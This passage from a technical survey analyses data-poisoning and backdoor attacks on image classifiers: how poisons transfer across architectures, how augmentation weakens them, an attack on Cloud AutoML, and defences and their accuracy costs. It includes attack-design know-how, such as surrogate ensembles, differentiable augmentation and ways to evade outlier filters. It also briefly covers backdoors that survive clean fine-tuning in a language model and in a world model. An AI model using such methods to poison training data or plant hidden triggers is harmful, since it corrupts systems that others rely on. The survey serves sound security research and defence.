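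To transfer to another architecture, the attack only needs the victim's own gradients for the poisons and the target to point in similar directions. It doesn't need them to match the surrogate's gradients, which can't be compared with the victim's because the two networks have different numbers of parameters. If a poison had no perturbation bound, it could become a copy of the target, and Geiping and colleagues note that the gradients would then match at any weights. A bounded poison can only approximate this match. Its changes should transfer if most networks would treat them as features of the target, but not if they exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate.

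Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much of an attack's effect survives on another network. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the pixels, computed on the surrogate, and $g$ the same gradient on the victim. The attacker moves the pixels a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $\hat g$. To first order, the objective on the victim then improves by

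$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the victim's gradient would gain $\varepsilon\|g\|$, so the cosine is the share of the effect that survives.

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the straight-line distance. If it instead limits the change to each pixel, the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $\hat g$. If a share $q$ of the summed absolute values of the victim's gradient comes from pixels where the two networks' gradients have the same sign, the attack keeps a share $2q-1$ of its effect. It keeps 20% when $q$ is 60%, and none when $q$ is 50%.

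Demontis and colleagues derived their result for evasion attacks and extended it to poisons that lower overall accuracy, for which $g$ is the hypergradient. The cosine in Witches' Brew instead compares two parameter gradients within one network. A large cosine doesn't guarantee that the surrogate's hypergradient agrees with the victim's, and Witches' Brew cites Demontis and colleagues' result only as an analogy.

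The formula also contains the size of the victim's gradient, $\|g\|$, which tends to be smaller in strongly regularized models. Transfer also depends on the stability of the surrogate's loss. If training the surrogate on another sample of the same kind of data would change its loss a lot, the attacker may have optimized the poisons for quirks of one sample. One reason to use an ensemble is that averaging the objective over several surrogates reduces this variation. In experiments with handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the victim's.

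### New seeds and new targets

An average success rate depends on which targets the attacker picks and which random seeds the victims use. For some targets, the outcome depends on the seed. When Huang and colleagues trained 300 victims on the same 500 poisoned dog images, about half classified the target bird as a dog. Results for other targets are more consistent. Of the 900 gradient-matching attacks by Xu and colleagues, about 59% succeeded on all eight victims.

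Training more victims therefore improves an estimate less than one might expect. With $n$ targets and $m$ victims per target, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ measures how much the success rate differs between targets and $\sigma_v^2$ how much outcomes differ between victims trained on the same poisons. Extra victims per target reduce only the second term.

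The CIFAR-10 results in Witches' Brew show how large the first term can be. On the six-layer network, the attack succeeded 86.25% of the time over ten targets with eight victims each, with a standard error of 9.43 points. Eighty independent trials would have given a standard error of 3.9 points, and about 13 would have given 9.43. The standard errors are also uncertain because there are so few targets. Witches' Brew reports the main ResNet-18 setting three times, with success rates of 90%, 91.25% and 90% and standard errors of 3.87, 6.14 and 4.74 points.

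The ten CIFAR-10 targets were three cars, two frogs, two planes, a dog, a cat and a truck, with no birds, deer, horses or ships. The choice of class can matter. When Huang and colleagues tried MetaPoison on every pair of classes, frogs were the easiest targets and trucks the hardest. They used five targets and two victims for each pair, so the figure for any single pair is rough.

Geiping and colleagues tuned their settings on other CIFAR-10 targets, which protects the result from overfitting to these ten, and they recommend that later researchers draw new targets. On ImageNet, their attack succeeded in eight of ten runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 44% to 97%.

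An attacker can prepare for new random seeds by using several surrogates with the same architecture. Souri and colleagues tested this for Sleeper Agent on ResNet-18, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and $\varepsilon = 16$. The table gives success rates with their reported errors.

| ResNet-18 surrogates | No retraining | Four rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.49% (±6.13) | 85.27% (±5.90) |
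| 2 | 64.70% (±5.65) | 87.40% (±6.23) |
| 4 | 74.81% (±4.10) | 88.45% (±6.00) |

Adding three surrogates gained 11 points without retraining but only 3 points with it, and either gain could be due to chance. Retraining one surrogate looks like the better use of compute. At 40 epochs per round, training one surrogate and then retraining it four times takes about 200 epochs and reaches 85%. Training four surrogates without retraining takes 160 epochs and reaches 75%. Training four surrogates and retraining each four times takes about 800 epochs.

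### A common benchmark

Most early attacks had never been tested on an unknown architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four of them in settings close to the original ones, then changed one part of the test at a time. In those settings, Poison Frogs succeeded 92% of the time, Convex Polytope 88%, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor 86% and the Hidden Trigger backdoor 69%. When the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's, Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Hidden Trigger all fell below 20%.

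Other changes to the test also lowered success rates. Hidden Trigger's success rate fell to 18% when a ResNet-18 replaced the small AlexNet variant used in its baseline. Poison Frogs succeeded only 7% of the time when tested on a mirror image of the attacker's original target, so the attack depended on the exact photograph as well as the network.

The original papers also tested few cases. The Poison Frogs experiments mostly used frogs as poisons and planes as targets, with 30 trials each. The Convex Polytope experiments used ships and frogs, with 50 trials each. Both papers reused the same pretrained models throughout. Success rates changed sharply when Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the classes at random.

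The benchmark fixes a list of 100 randomly chosen targets and the images to be poisoned for each, so that every attack faces the same cases. It has two parts, one for victims that train a new last layer on a frozen feature extractor and one for victims that train from scratch. The attacker gets one pretrained model. The table gives success rates for the frozen-extractor part, first when the victim uses the attacker's extractor and then averaged over two other extractors.

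| Attack | CIFAR-10, same extractor | CIFAR-10, others | TinyImageNet, same extractor | TinyImageNet, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Poison Frogs | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Hidden Trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by about nine-tenths on both datasets. The comparison puts the two polytope attacks at a disadvantage, because they normally use several surrogates to find poisons that work on an unknown network. It still shows that an attack can succeed almost every time on a known extractor and rarely on another.

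For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker has a ResNet-18, and each trial trains one ResNet-18, one MobileNetV2 and one VGG11. The headline score is the average of the three, so it mixes a grey-box test with two black-box tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 26% for Witches' Brew, while Geiping and colleagues measured 29.67%. Over 300 victims, the difference comes to 11 successes and may be chance. (Both papers print 2.67% for Hidden Trigger, but the three rates behind it, 0%, 4% and 1%, average 1.67%, so at least one printed figure is wrong.)

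The from-scratch test on TinyImageNet doesn't involve a new architecture and has only 25 trials. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of them (44%) and Witches' Brew in 8 (32%). A difference of three successes is too small to establish that Bullseye Polytope is the better attack on that dataset.

### Ensembles of different architectures

The table shows where Witches' Brew transfers by giving its success rate against each victim. These rates are for the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 1% of the training set poisoned and $\varepsilon = 8$.

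| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 keep most of their effect on MobileNetV2 and very little on VGG11. Adding more ResNet-18s to the ensemble doesn't help on either. Adding the other architectures raises the success rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, far more than chance could explain with 100 trials. It hardly changes the rate on MobileNetV2, even though the mixed ensemble includes two MobileNetV2 surrogates.

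However, the mixed ensemble contains every architecture that the victims use. The result shows that one set of poisons can work on several networks the attacker has anticipated, which is useful to an attacker who can list the likely ones, but it doesn't show whether the poisons work on a network left out of the ensemble.

Souri and colleagues ran that test for Sleeper Agent, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and $\varepsilon = 16$. The averages below are recalculated from the individual rates because three of the four printed averages (29.86%, 58.44% and 73.30%) are slightly off.

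| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | – | 29.10% | 31.96% | 30.53% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.30% | – | 46.48% | 58.39% |
| Four, victim's architecture left out | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% | 53.60% |
| Six, victim's architecture included | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% | 73.70% |

The first two averages leave out a victim, so it is easier to compare results within each column. On VGG11, the success rate rises from 32% with a single ResNet-18 to 55% with an ensemble of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and to 85% when the ensemble also includes VGG11. Leaving the victim's architecture out of the ensemble lowers success by 30 percentage points for VGG11 and 25 for MobileNetV2, but only 5 for ResNet-18.

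Poisons built with a single ResNet-18 surrogate had reached 85% on other ResNet-18 networks, so a new architecture removed nearly two-thirds of the effect. An ensemble that excludes the victim's architecture recovers a good part of that loss. The size of the ensemble's gain is uncertain because only the single surrogate was retrained on the poisons. Retraining helps on the same architecture, but it could also fit the poisons more closely to ResNet-18 and make them transfer worse.

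ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, so the 70% in the second row comes from a test on a closely related architecture. Yet the ensemble without any ResNet did almost as well on ResNet-18, at 63%. Sleeper Agent's poisons can evidently exploit something these three designs share.

### Which network makes the better surrogate?

Transfer between two architectures can be much better in one direction than in the other. Huang and colleagues made MetaPoison poisons on three architectures (their six-layer network, VGG13 and ResNet20), then tested each set on the other two. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the others. Poisons made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20 than ResNet20 poisons did on VGG13.

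Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be batch normalization, which their VGG13 lacks and which may have a regularizing effect when the attacker optimizes the poisons. This fits the analysis by Demontis and colleagues, in which simpler or more strongly regularized surrogates have a more stable loss, so poisons made on them tend to transfer better. The size of the victim's gradient could also explain the difference between the two directions of transfer, but the cosine between the two networks' gradients can't, since it is the same whichever network is the surrogate. If small changes in the training data affect VGG13 more than other networks, it will be an easier victim for poisons from any surrogate. Testing a VGG13 with batch normalization would help to separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not try one.

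The Sleeper Agent results don't support, as a general rule, the advice that attackers should use the strongest architecture they have. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on ResNet-18, while poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 32% of the time on VGG11. Souri and colleagues had chosen VGG11 to simulate an attacker with a weaker network than the victim's. A single VGG11 was also almost as effective against ResNet-18 as the four-network ensemble that excluded it, so choosing the right surrogate can matter about as much as adding more.

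MetaPoison's 70% can't be compared directly with the 8% that Witches' Brew achieved from ResNet-18 to VGG11, because the tests differ in ways that favour MetaPoison. Its victim models were trained without augmentation, though in a separate test by Huang and colleagues, augmentation weakened the poisons only somewhat. MetaPoison also allowed a colour shift on top of $\varepsilon = 8$. Its ensemble of surrogates at different stages of training may help with transfer too, but the comparison can't isolate that effect.

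### Vision transformers

ResNet, VGG and MobileNet are all convolutional networks. A vision transformer, such as DeiT, instead divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, so poisons that exploit how convolutional filters process images may not affect it.

The dataset-marking experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues give some evidence on transfer between architectures. The victim recognized most of the random keys when it and the surrogate were both DeiT networks, but only about one in ten when the surrogate was a ResNet-18. The victim's augmentation also differed, so the change of architecture may not account for the whole drop. A targeted attack needs the planted label to become the top prediction, and this rarely happened even when both networks were DeiTs.

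### Google's Cloud AutoML

Google's Cloud AutoML trained image classifiers on customers' uploaded data without disclosing the architecture or training program. Huang et al. and Geiping et al. both attacked it in 2020, using its setting for accurate models that run on phones.

| | MetaPoison | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Surrogate architecture | ResNet20 | ResNet-18 |
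| Share of the training set poisoned | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perturbation bound | $\varepsilon = 8$ and a colour shift | $\varepsilon = 32$ |
| Targets | 10 birds | 1 otter |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Adversarial class was the top prediction | over 15% | 1 of 5 |

MetaPoison's result comes from 20 models, two for each bird. A rate above 15% therefore means at least four successes, and four would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. The attacker altered 250 dog images, or 5% of the dogs in CIFAR-10. The poisons had little effect on validation accuracy.

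In the Witches' Brew test, the attacker wanted the model to classify an image of an otter as a Labrador retriever. "Labrador retriever" was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one. One success in five runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the success rate. This estimate applies only to the otter image, since Geiping and colleagues tried no other target.

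The attacker also had unusually loose limits. The perturbation bound of 32 is four times the benchmark's, and Geiping and colleagues say that attacking AutoML required the increase. The poison budget of 0.1% equals the size of an average ImageNet class, so nearly every Labrador photograph in the training set was a poison. An outsider who posts a few pictures on the web would have much less influence.

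The two tests differ too much to show which attack transfers better, but they show that poisons made on a public architecture can sometimes change the predictions of a commercial system whose design the attacker doesn't know. Because Google hid the training procedure, it is unclear whether these models started from random weights. If the service fine-tuned a pretrained network, neither test attacked from-scratch training.

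## Data augmentation and changes in the training recipe

A victim can use the attacker's architecture but train it differently from the surrogate. The most common difference is data augmentation, which alters each image slightly every time the network trains on it. Ordinary crops and flips can undo most of the effect of Witches' Brew unless the attacker planned for them. Changes in learning rate and batch size seem to matter less.

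### Why crops and flips disturb a poison

The usual CIFAR-10 recipe, which Geiping and colleagues also follow, adds a four-pixel border to each image, takes a random crop of the original size and flips it left to right half the time. The crop has nine possible positions in each direction, so with the flip each image has 162 possible versions. Over 40 epochs, a victim model has only a 22% chance of training at least once on a given poison exactly as the attacker released it.

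A dog shifted by two pixels is still obviously a dog, but the perturbation depends much more on its exact position. The attacker raises or lowers each pixel according to the gradient at that spot. After a one-pixel shift, each change lands on a neighbouring position, and if the gradient there has the opposite sign, the change works against the attacker. Convolutional layers limit the damage because they apply the same filters everywhere, but many networks also have layers that skip positions, so a shifted image doesn't simply produce shifted features.

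### Optimizing for an average over transformations

The attacker can prepare for augmentation by applying it while optimizing the poisons. Let $T$ be a random transformation and $\mathcal{B}_T$ the gradient-matching loss computed on the transformed poisons. The attacker then minimizes the average

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathcal{B}_T(\Delta,\theta)\big].$$

At each update, the program applies a new random shift, crop and possible flip to each poison, then backpropagates the loss through the transformation to the original pixels. This is called differentiable augmentation.

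A random shift can move a pixel to a position between four others, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For a point 0.3 of a pixel to the right and 0.6 of a pixel down, the weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. Each transformed pixel is therefore a linear function of the original ones. If we write the transformation as a matrix $T$ and the transformed poison as $z = T(x+\Delta)$, the chain rule gives

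$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{B}_T = T^\top \nabla_z \mathcal{B}_T .$$

The gradient at a transformed pixel goes back to its four source pixels in the same proportions used to compute it. A change that helps under one crop and hurts under another receives gradients of opposite sign, which tend to cancel over 250 updates, while changes that help under most crops accumulate.

Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a 1% budget and $\varepsilon = 16$. The table reproduces their results as printed.

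| Surrogates | Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim augments | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% (±0.00) |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.50% (±12.27) |
| 8 | no | no | 78.75% (±11.77) |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% (±6.14) |

The "no" for the victim in the eight-surrogate row is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it means adding seven surrogates lowered the success rate from 100% to 78.75% in the easiest setting. Yet the caption presents differentiable augmentation as a replacement for the large ensemble, and the text says both make the poisons more robust. Those statements make sense only if the victims in that row also augmented their data, in which case the ensemble raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75%.

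On that reading, one surrogate with simulated augmentation did at least as well as eight without it. The gap of 12.5 points is within the sampling error, but by the earlier epoch counts, training eight surrogates and using all of them in every update would take about 640 epochs, compared with 80 for one. Simulated augmentation adds very little computation, since each update still uses one version of each poison.

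The attacker has to guess which transformations the victim will use. For crops and flips that is easy, because nearly everyone uses them.

### Learning rate, batch size and regularization

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest test of other changes in the training recipe. They optimized MetaPoison's poisons for a six-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images, no weight decay and no augmentation. They then changed these settings for the victim models, training 30 models for each of ten target birds. The poisons were robust overall, though augmentation and large changes in learning rate or batch size weakened them somewhat.

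A first-order estimate suggests why the learning rate and batch size matter so little. If the parameters don't move far during an epoch, the total update is roughly

$$-\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $g_i$ the training gradient of image $i$. Changing $\alpha$ or $B$ scales the poisons' contribution and the clean images' contribution by the same factor, so their relative influence stays the same. The estimate fails when the steps are large, which fits the weaker results at extreme settings.

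MetaPoison withstood augmentation it had never simulated, which is harder to explain and surprised Huang and colleagues. Its 24 surrogates may be part of the reason, if an ensemble protects gradient matching in the same way. Its colour shift may also help, because the shift depends only on a pixel's colour, not its position, so cropping or flipping the image leaves it intact. Nobody has tested either explanation by removing the ensemble or the colour shift and then augmenting the victim's data.

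### Mixing images together

Some augmentations change images far more than a crop does. Mixup averages $k$ random training images and averages their labels with the same weights:

$$\hat x = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

Mixup blends two images and their labels, so an equal mixture of a frog and a truck is labeled "half frog, half truck". CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label in proportion to the area each image covers. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle and leaves the label unchanged. MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. People normally use these methods to improve accuracy on new images.

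Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, proposed strong data augmentation, including mixup, as a defence. They argue that a targeted attack bends the decision boundary around a single image, leaving that image in a small pocket of the wrong class. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions gradually between images, which should remove such pockets.

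Mixing also weakens the perturbation. At equal weights, a change of 16 units shrinks to 8 in a mixture of two images and to 4 in a mixture of four. This dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the weaker changes also occur more often. If the victim makes as many mixtures of $k$ images as there are images, each poison appears in $k$ mixtures on average. The gradient changes too, because the attacker matched the gradient of a frog labelled "frog", while the victim computes the gradient of a mixture with a mixed label.

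The table gives their results for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and $\varepsilon = 16$. The adaptive attacker knows which augmentation the victim uses and trains the surrogate with it.

| Victim's augmentation | Success, unaware attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
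| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The results support the claim that strong augmentation weakens poisoning, but not that it does so without losing accuracy. Two-way mixup, CutMix and cutout lower accuracy by about half a percentage point, and an adaptive attacker still succeeds at least 60% of the time. Four-way mixup and MaxUp are much better defences against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but they lower accuracy by 4.6 and 6 points. The adaptive attacker still succeeds against four-way mixup more than half the time.

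The adaptive attack may also not be the strongest possible. It trains the surrogate with mixup, but Borgnia and colleagues don't describe optimizing the poisons through the mixing step, as differentiable augmentation allows for crops. An attacker who did that might recover more of the attack's lost success rate.

Each rate comes from very few runs. Nine successes in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 68%, and the choice of targets matters because some images are much easier to attack than others, as Xu and colleagues found. Four months later, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, gave some of the same rates more precisely. It reports that all results average 20 trials, which would make every rate a multiple of 5%, but it lists 72.73%, 81.25% and 5.26%, which fit 8 successes in 11 runs, 13 in 16 and 1 in 19. Some runs are apparently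 missing. CutMix looks more effective against the adaptive attacker than against the unaware one, but the difference is only three runs in 20 and is probably noise.

The 2021 paper also tested other attacks, again with 20 trials each and attackers who did not adapt.

| Attack | Crops and flips only | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
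| Hidden Trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |

Convex Polytope was the most resistant, which Borgnia and colleagues attribute to its poisons surrounding the target instead of each working alone. The effect is not confined to CIFAR-10, since on ImageNet mixing two images lowered the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 50%, and mixing four lowered it to 30%, with ten trials per setting.

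For a simple patch trigger, the choice of augmentation mattered more. When 10% of the adversarial class carried the patch, mixup reduced the success rate from 45.6% to 23.9% and CutMix to 7%. When every image in the class carried it, mixup had no effect, while CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup averages two images, which only makes the patch fainter. CutMix often cuts the patch off or pastes in a piece of the image that doesn't contain it, so the network has to learn the rest of the picture.

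### Sleeper Agent under mixup

Mixup had less effect on Sleeper Agent, whose poisons don't contain the patch. Souri and colleagues measured a success rate of 69.75% (±10.77) when the victim used mixup, against 85.27% (±5.90) without it. Validation accuracy with mixup was 91.32%, less than a point below normal. The error bars are wide enough that the 15-point drop could be chance. Even if the drop is real, mixup offers little protection, because the backdoor still worked on about 70% of triggered images.

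Mixup may help less here because a backdoor has to change the prediction for a whole class of triggered images rather than in a small pocket, and a smoother decision boundary need not prevent that. But the Hidden Trigger backdoor also covers a whole class, and mixup cut its success by two-thirds. That attack relies on feature collision, and its poisons may be easier to disturb. Souri and colleagues retrain their surrogate on the poisons, which could make the poisons more robust, but they didn't test mixup without the retraining.

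### Training for longer

Longer training exposes the victim's model to both the poisons and the clean images more often. In the 200-epoch runs of Huang and colleagues, ResNet20 had fitted the training set almost perfectly after about 50 epochs, and the effect on the target then levelled off. A plateau is expected once the training loss is near zero, since both the poisons and the clean images then have very small gradients.

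These victim models used no augmentation or weight decay, both of which make the gradients fade more slowly. The dataset-marking experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues support the opposite conclusion, since none of the labels they planted on photographs remained after 800 epochs of training. Long training may therefore gradually erase a weak association with a natural image, at least at their small budget of 0.1%.

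### Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards

A victim might also train on the poisons once and later fine-tune the model on clean data. There seem to be no published measurements of this for gradient-matched image poisons. Fine-tuning could remove the poisons' effect or leave it in place. The alignment measurements for Witches' Brew suggest that clean data tends to push the target back towards its true class, but the push is weak if the model already fits the clean data.

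The closest recent measurements come from other kinds of model and attack. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model for three epochs on data with poisoned reasoning, then for three more on an equally large clean set, and the attack still worked. *When the World Lies* (2026) backdoored a world model, which predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Each time it fine-tuned the world model on clean data, it used the result to train a new agent. The table gives the agents' scores without and with the trigger when the world model was fine-tuned on the full clean dataset.

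| Fine-tuning learning rate | Backdoored world model | Clean world model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |

Gentle fine-tuning left the backdoor in place. The highest learning rate removed it, but the same treatment ruined the clean model. With less clean data, the highest learning rate reduced both models' scores to about 50. These results make it unwise to assume that later clean training will remove a poison, but they don't show how long a gradient-matched image poison would last.

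### Retraining on partly cleaned data

Retraining from random weights on cleaned data removes any effect stored in the old model, so the outcome depends on how many poisons remain. Witches' Brew still worked when Geiping and colleagues removed half of the ImageNet data at random, but random removal takes out clean images and poisons at the same rate, so the poisons' share of the data stayed roughly the same. A filter that removes mainly poisons lowers their share.

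Sleeper Agent's results at different budgets roughly indicate how thorough such a filter must be. A filter that finds half of 500 poisons might lower the success rate only from 85% to 72%, and one that finds 90% might still leave the backdoor working on a quarter of triggered images. These estimates are rough because Sleeper Agent optimized each smaller set separately, but in MetaPoison, subsets of a larger poison set worked even better than sets optimized at the smaller size.

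The recent paper *SAGE* filters CIFAR-10 before training. Against three targeted attacks, including gradient matching, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data. This left at most 20 poisons, or about 0.04% of the dataset, and the attacks succeeded no more than 5% of the time.

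## Defences and what they cost in accuracy

A defender can remove suspicious images before training, change the training procedure, or try to repair the model afterwards. Most of these defences lower accuracy on clean images, and on CIFAR-10 even a small drop can matter. A network with 95% accuracy misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 test images, and losing 2.5 percentage points raises that to 750.

A low attack success rate is also weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker didn't know about the defence. Most of the tests use poisons made without the defence in mind.

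### Filters that look for outliers

Geiping and colleagues tested filtering against their own attack by discarding the 10% of the adversarial class that looked most unusual in feature space. With a 4% budget, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in that class were poisons, so discarding 500 images at random would remove about 200 poisons. The filter removed 248, which is better than chance but of little use, because it also discarded 252 clean images and reduced the poisons' share of the class only from 40% to 39%.

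Two older filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, do better. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and discards the images furthest along it. Activation clustering splits each class's features into two groups and discards the smaller one. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. The gradient-matching figures come from Yang and colleagues, who developed EPIc, and use $\varepsilon = 8$ and 200 epochs of training. The Sleeper Agent figures come from *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) and use $\varepsilon = 16$ and 40 epochs.

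| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Sleeper Agent: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 83.48% | 91.56% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Differential privacy | 2% | 80.71% | 13.14% | 70.00% |
| EPIc, mild setting | 2.3% | 92.50% | 23.93% | 89.56% |
| EPIc, stricter setting | 1.0% | 89.71% | 9.10% | 86.21% |
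| Friendly and random noise | – | – | 21.52% | 89.76% |

Spectral signatures lowers accuracy by about two points but leaves more than a third of triggered images misclassified. Activation clustering prevents more of these misclassifications but lowers accuracy by 19 points. It discards the smaller group in every class, and in nine of the ten classes all the discarded images are clean.

Defences designed for other backdoors had little effect on Sleeper Agent. The attack still had a 63% success rate against STRIP, which blends each test input with other images and flags inputs whose predictions barely change. Its success rate was 85% against Neural Cleanse, which searches the trained model for a small pattern that sends every image to one class. One possible reason is that Sleeper Agent trains its trigger on a single source class, so such a pattern may not exist.

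None of these tests let the attacker prepare for the filter. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat outlier filters by placing the poisons close together or by optimizing them to avoid detection.

### Differential privacy

Differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise, nearly stopped gradient matching, but the model made almost four times as many mistakes as an undefended one. Against Sleeper Agent, it lowered accuracy by more than 21 points, and the attack still had a success rate of 13%.

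The formal guarantee holds against all attackers, including adaptive ones, but it weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. In its simplest form, it says that one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\eta}$, and 500 examples by at most $e^{500\eta}$. Even at $\eta = 0.01$, where one image can change a probability by only about 1%, 500 images could change it by a factor of 148. The protection in the table therefore comes from the practical effect of clipping and noise. The noise probably matters more, because gradient matching relies on the direction of a poison's gradient, and clipping changes only its length.

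### EPIc and isolated gradients

EPIc drops images whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class. It runs during training:

1. Train normally for a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images, called medoids, so that every image's gradient is as close as possible to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign each remaining image to the medoid with the closest gradient.
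4. Drop every medoid to which no other image belongs.
5. Train for a few more epochs, then return to step 2.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of image $i$ and $S$ for the set of medoids, step 2 minimizes

$$\sum_i \min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|.$$

To save time, EPIc uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. An isolated image adds a large distance to the sum unless it becomes a medoid. Suppose five images have gradients 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and EPIc may choose two medoids. The best choice is 20 and either 1 or 2, which gives a total distance of 4. No other image is assigned to the medoid at 20, so EPIc drops that image.

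Yang and colleagues explain that effective poisons end up isolated, even though they all imitate the same target, because each starts from a different base image and takes its own path towards the target's gradient. In their measurements, the poisons became more similar to the target during training but had little similarity to each other after a few epochs.

An attack can succeed even though each poison looks like an outlier. Suppose 40 poisons have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the target's gradient, and the parts that don't match the target are perpendicular to each other. Any two poison gradients then have a cosine of only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, but the sum of all 40 has a cosine of 0.89 with the target's gradient, because the matching parts add up faster than the others.

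When Yang and colleagues used simpler signals instead, dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

A retest in *SAGE* suggests that EPIc finds few poisons overall. EPIc discarded about 40% of CIFAR-10 but fewer than 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons on average, while discarding 40% at random would have removed about 200. This is consistent with the finding by Yang and colleagues that ineffective poisons resemble each other and form large groups, which EPIc keeps. If only about 40 poisons are effective, removing 60 could be enough. But the retest counted all poisons together, so it does not show whether EPIc removed the effective ones.

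Losing so many clean images matters most when the training set is small. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, applied EPIc while training a classifier on only 500 images with a frozen feature extractor. EPIc stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at the mild setting, and to below 33% at the strictest.

Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence, but their gradient-matching poisons came from the published benchmark, so nobody had adapted them to EPIc. An adaptive attacker would try to make effective poisons resemble each other, either by making their gradients follow similar paths during training or by choosing suitable base images. Yang and colleagues expect the first approach to take too much computation and leave the second to future work.

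### Friendly noise

If an effective poison sits in a sharp region of the loss, small changes to its pixels change its gradient a lot. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise to every training image. To protect accuracy, they optimize part of the noise so that it hardly affects the model's predictions. For image $x_i$, they look for noise $\nu_i$ that minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x_i+\nu_i,\theta)\,\|\,F(x_i,\theta)\big) - \lambda\|\nu_i\|_2, \qquad \|\nu_i\|_\infty \le 16.$$

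The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and the second rewards larger noise. The defender computes this "friendly" noise once, after about five epochs, and keeps it for the rest of training. The defender also adds fresh random noise at every training step, for example 16 units up or down at each pixel.

In 20 gradient-matching attacks at $\varepsilon = 16$, the defence reduced the success rate from 75% to 0% and accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with 48 for EPIc.

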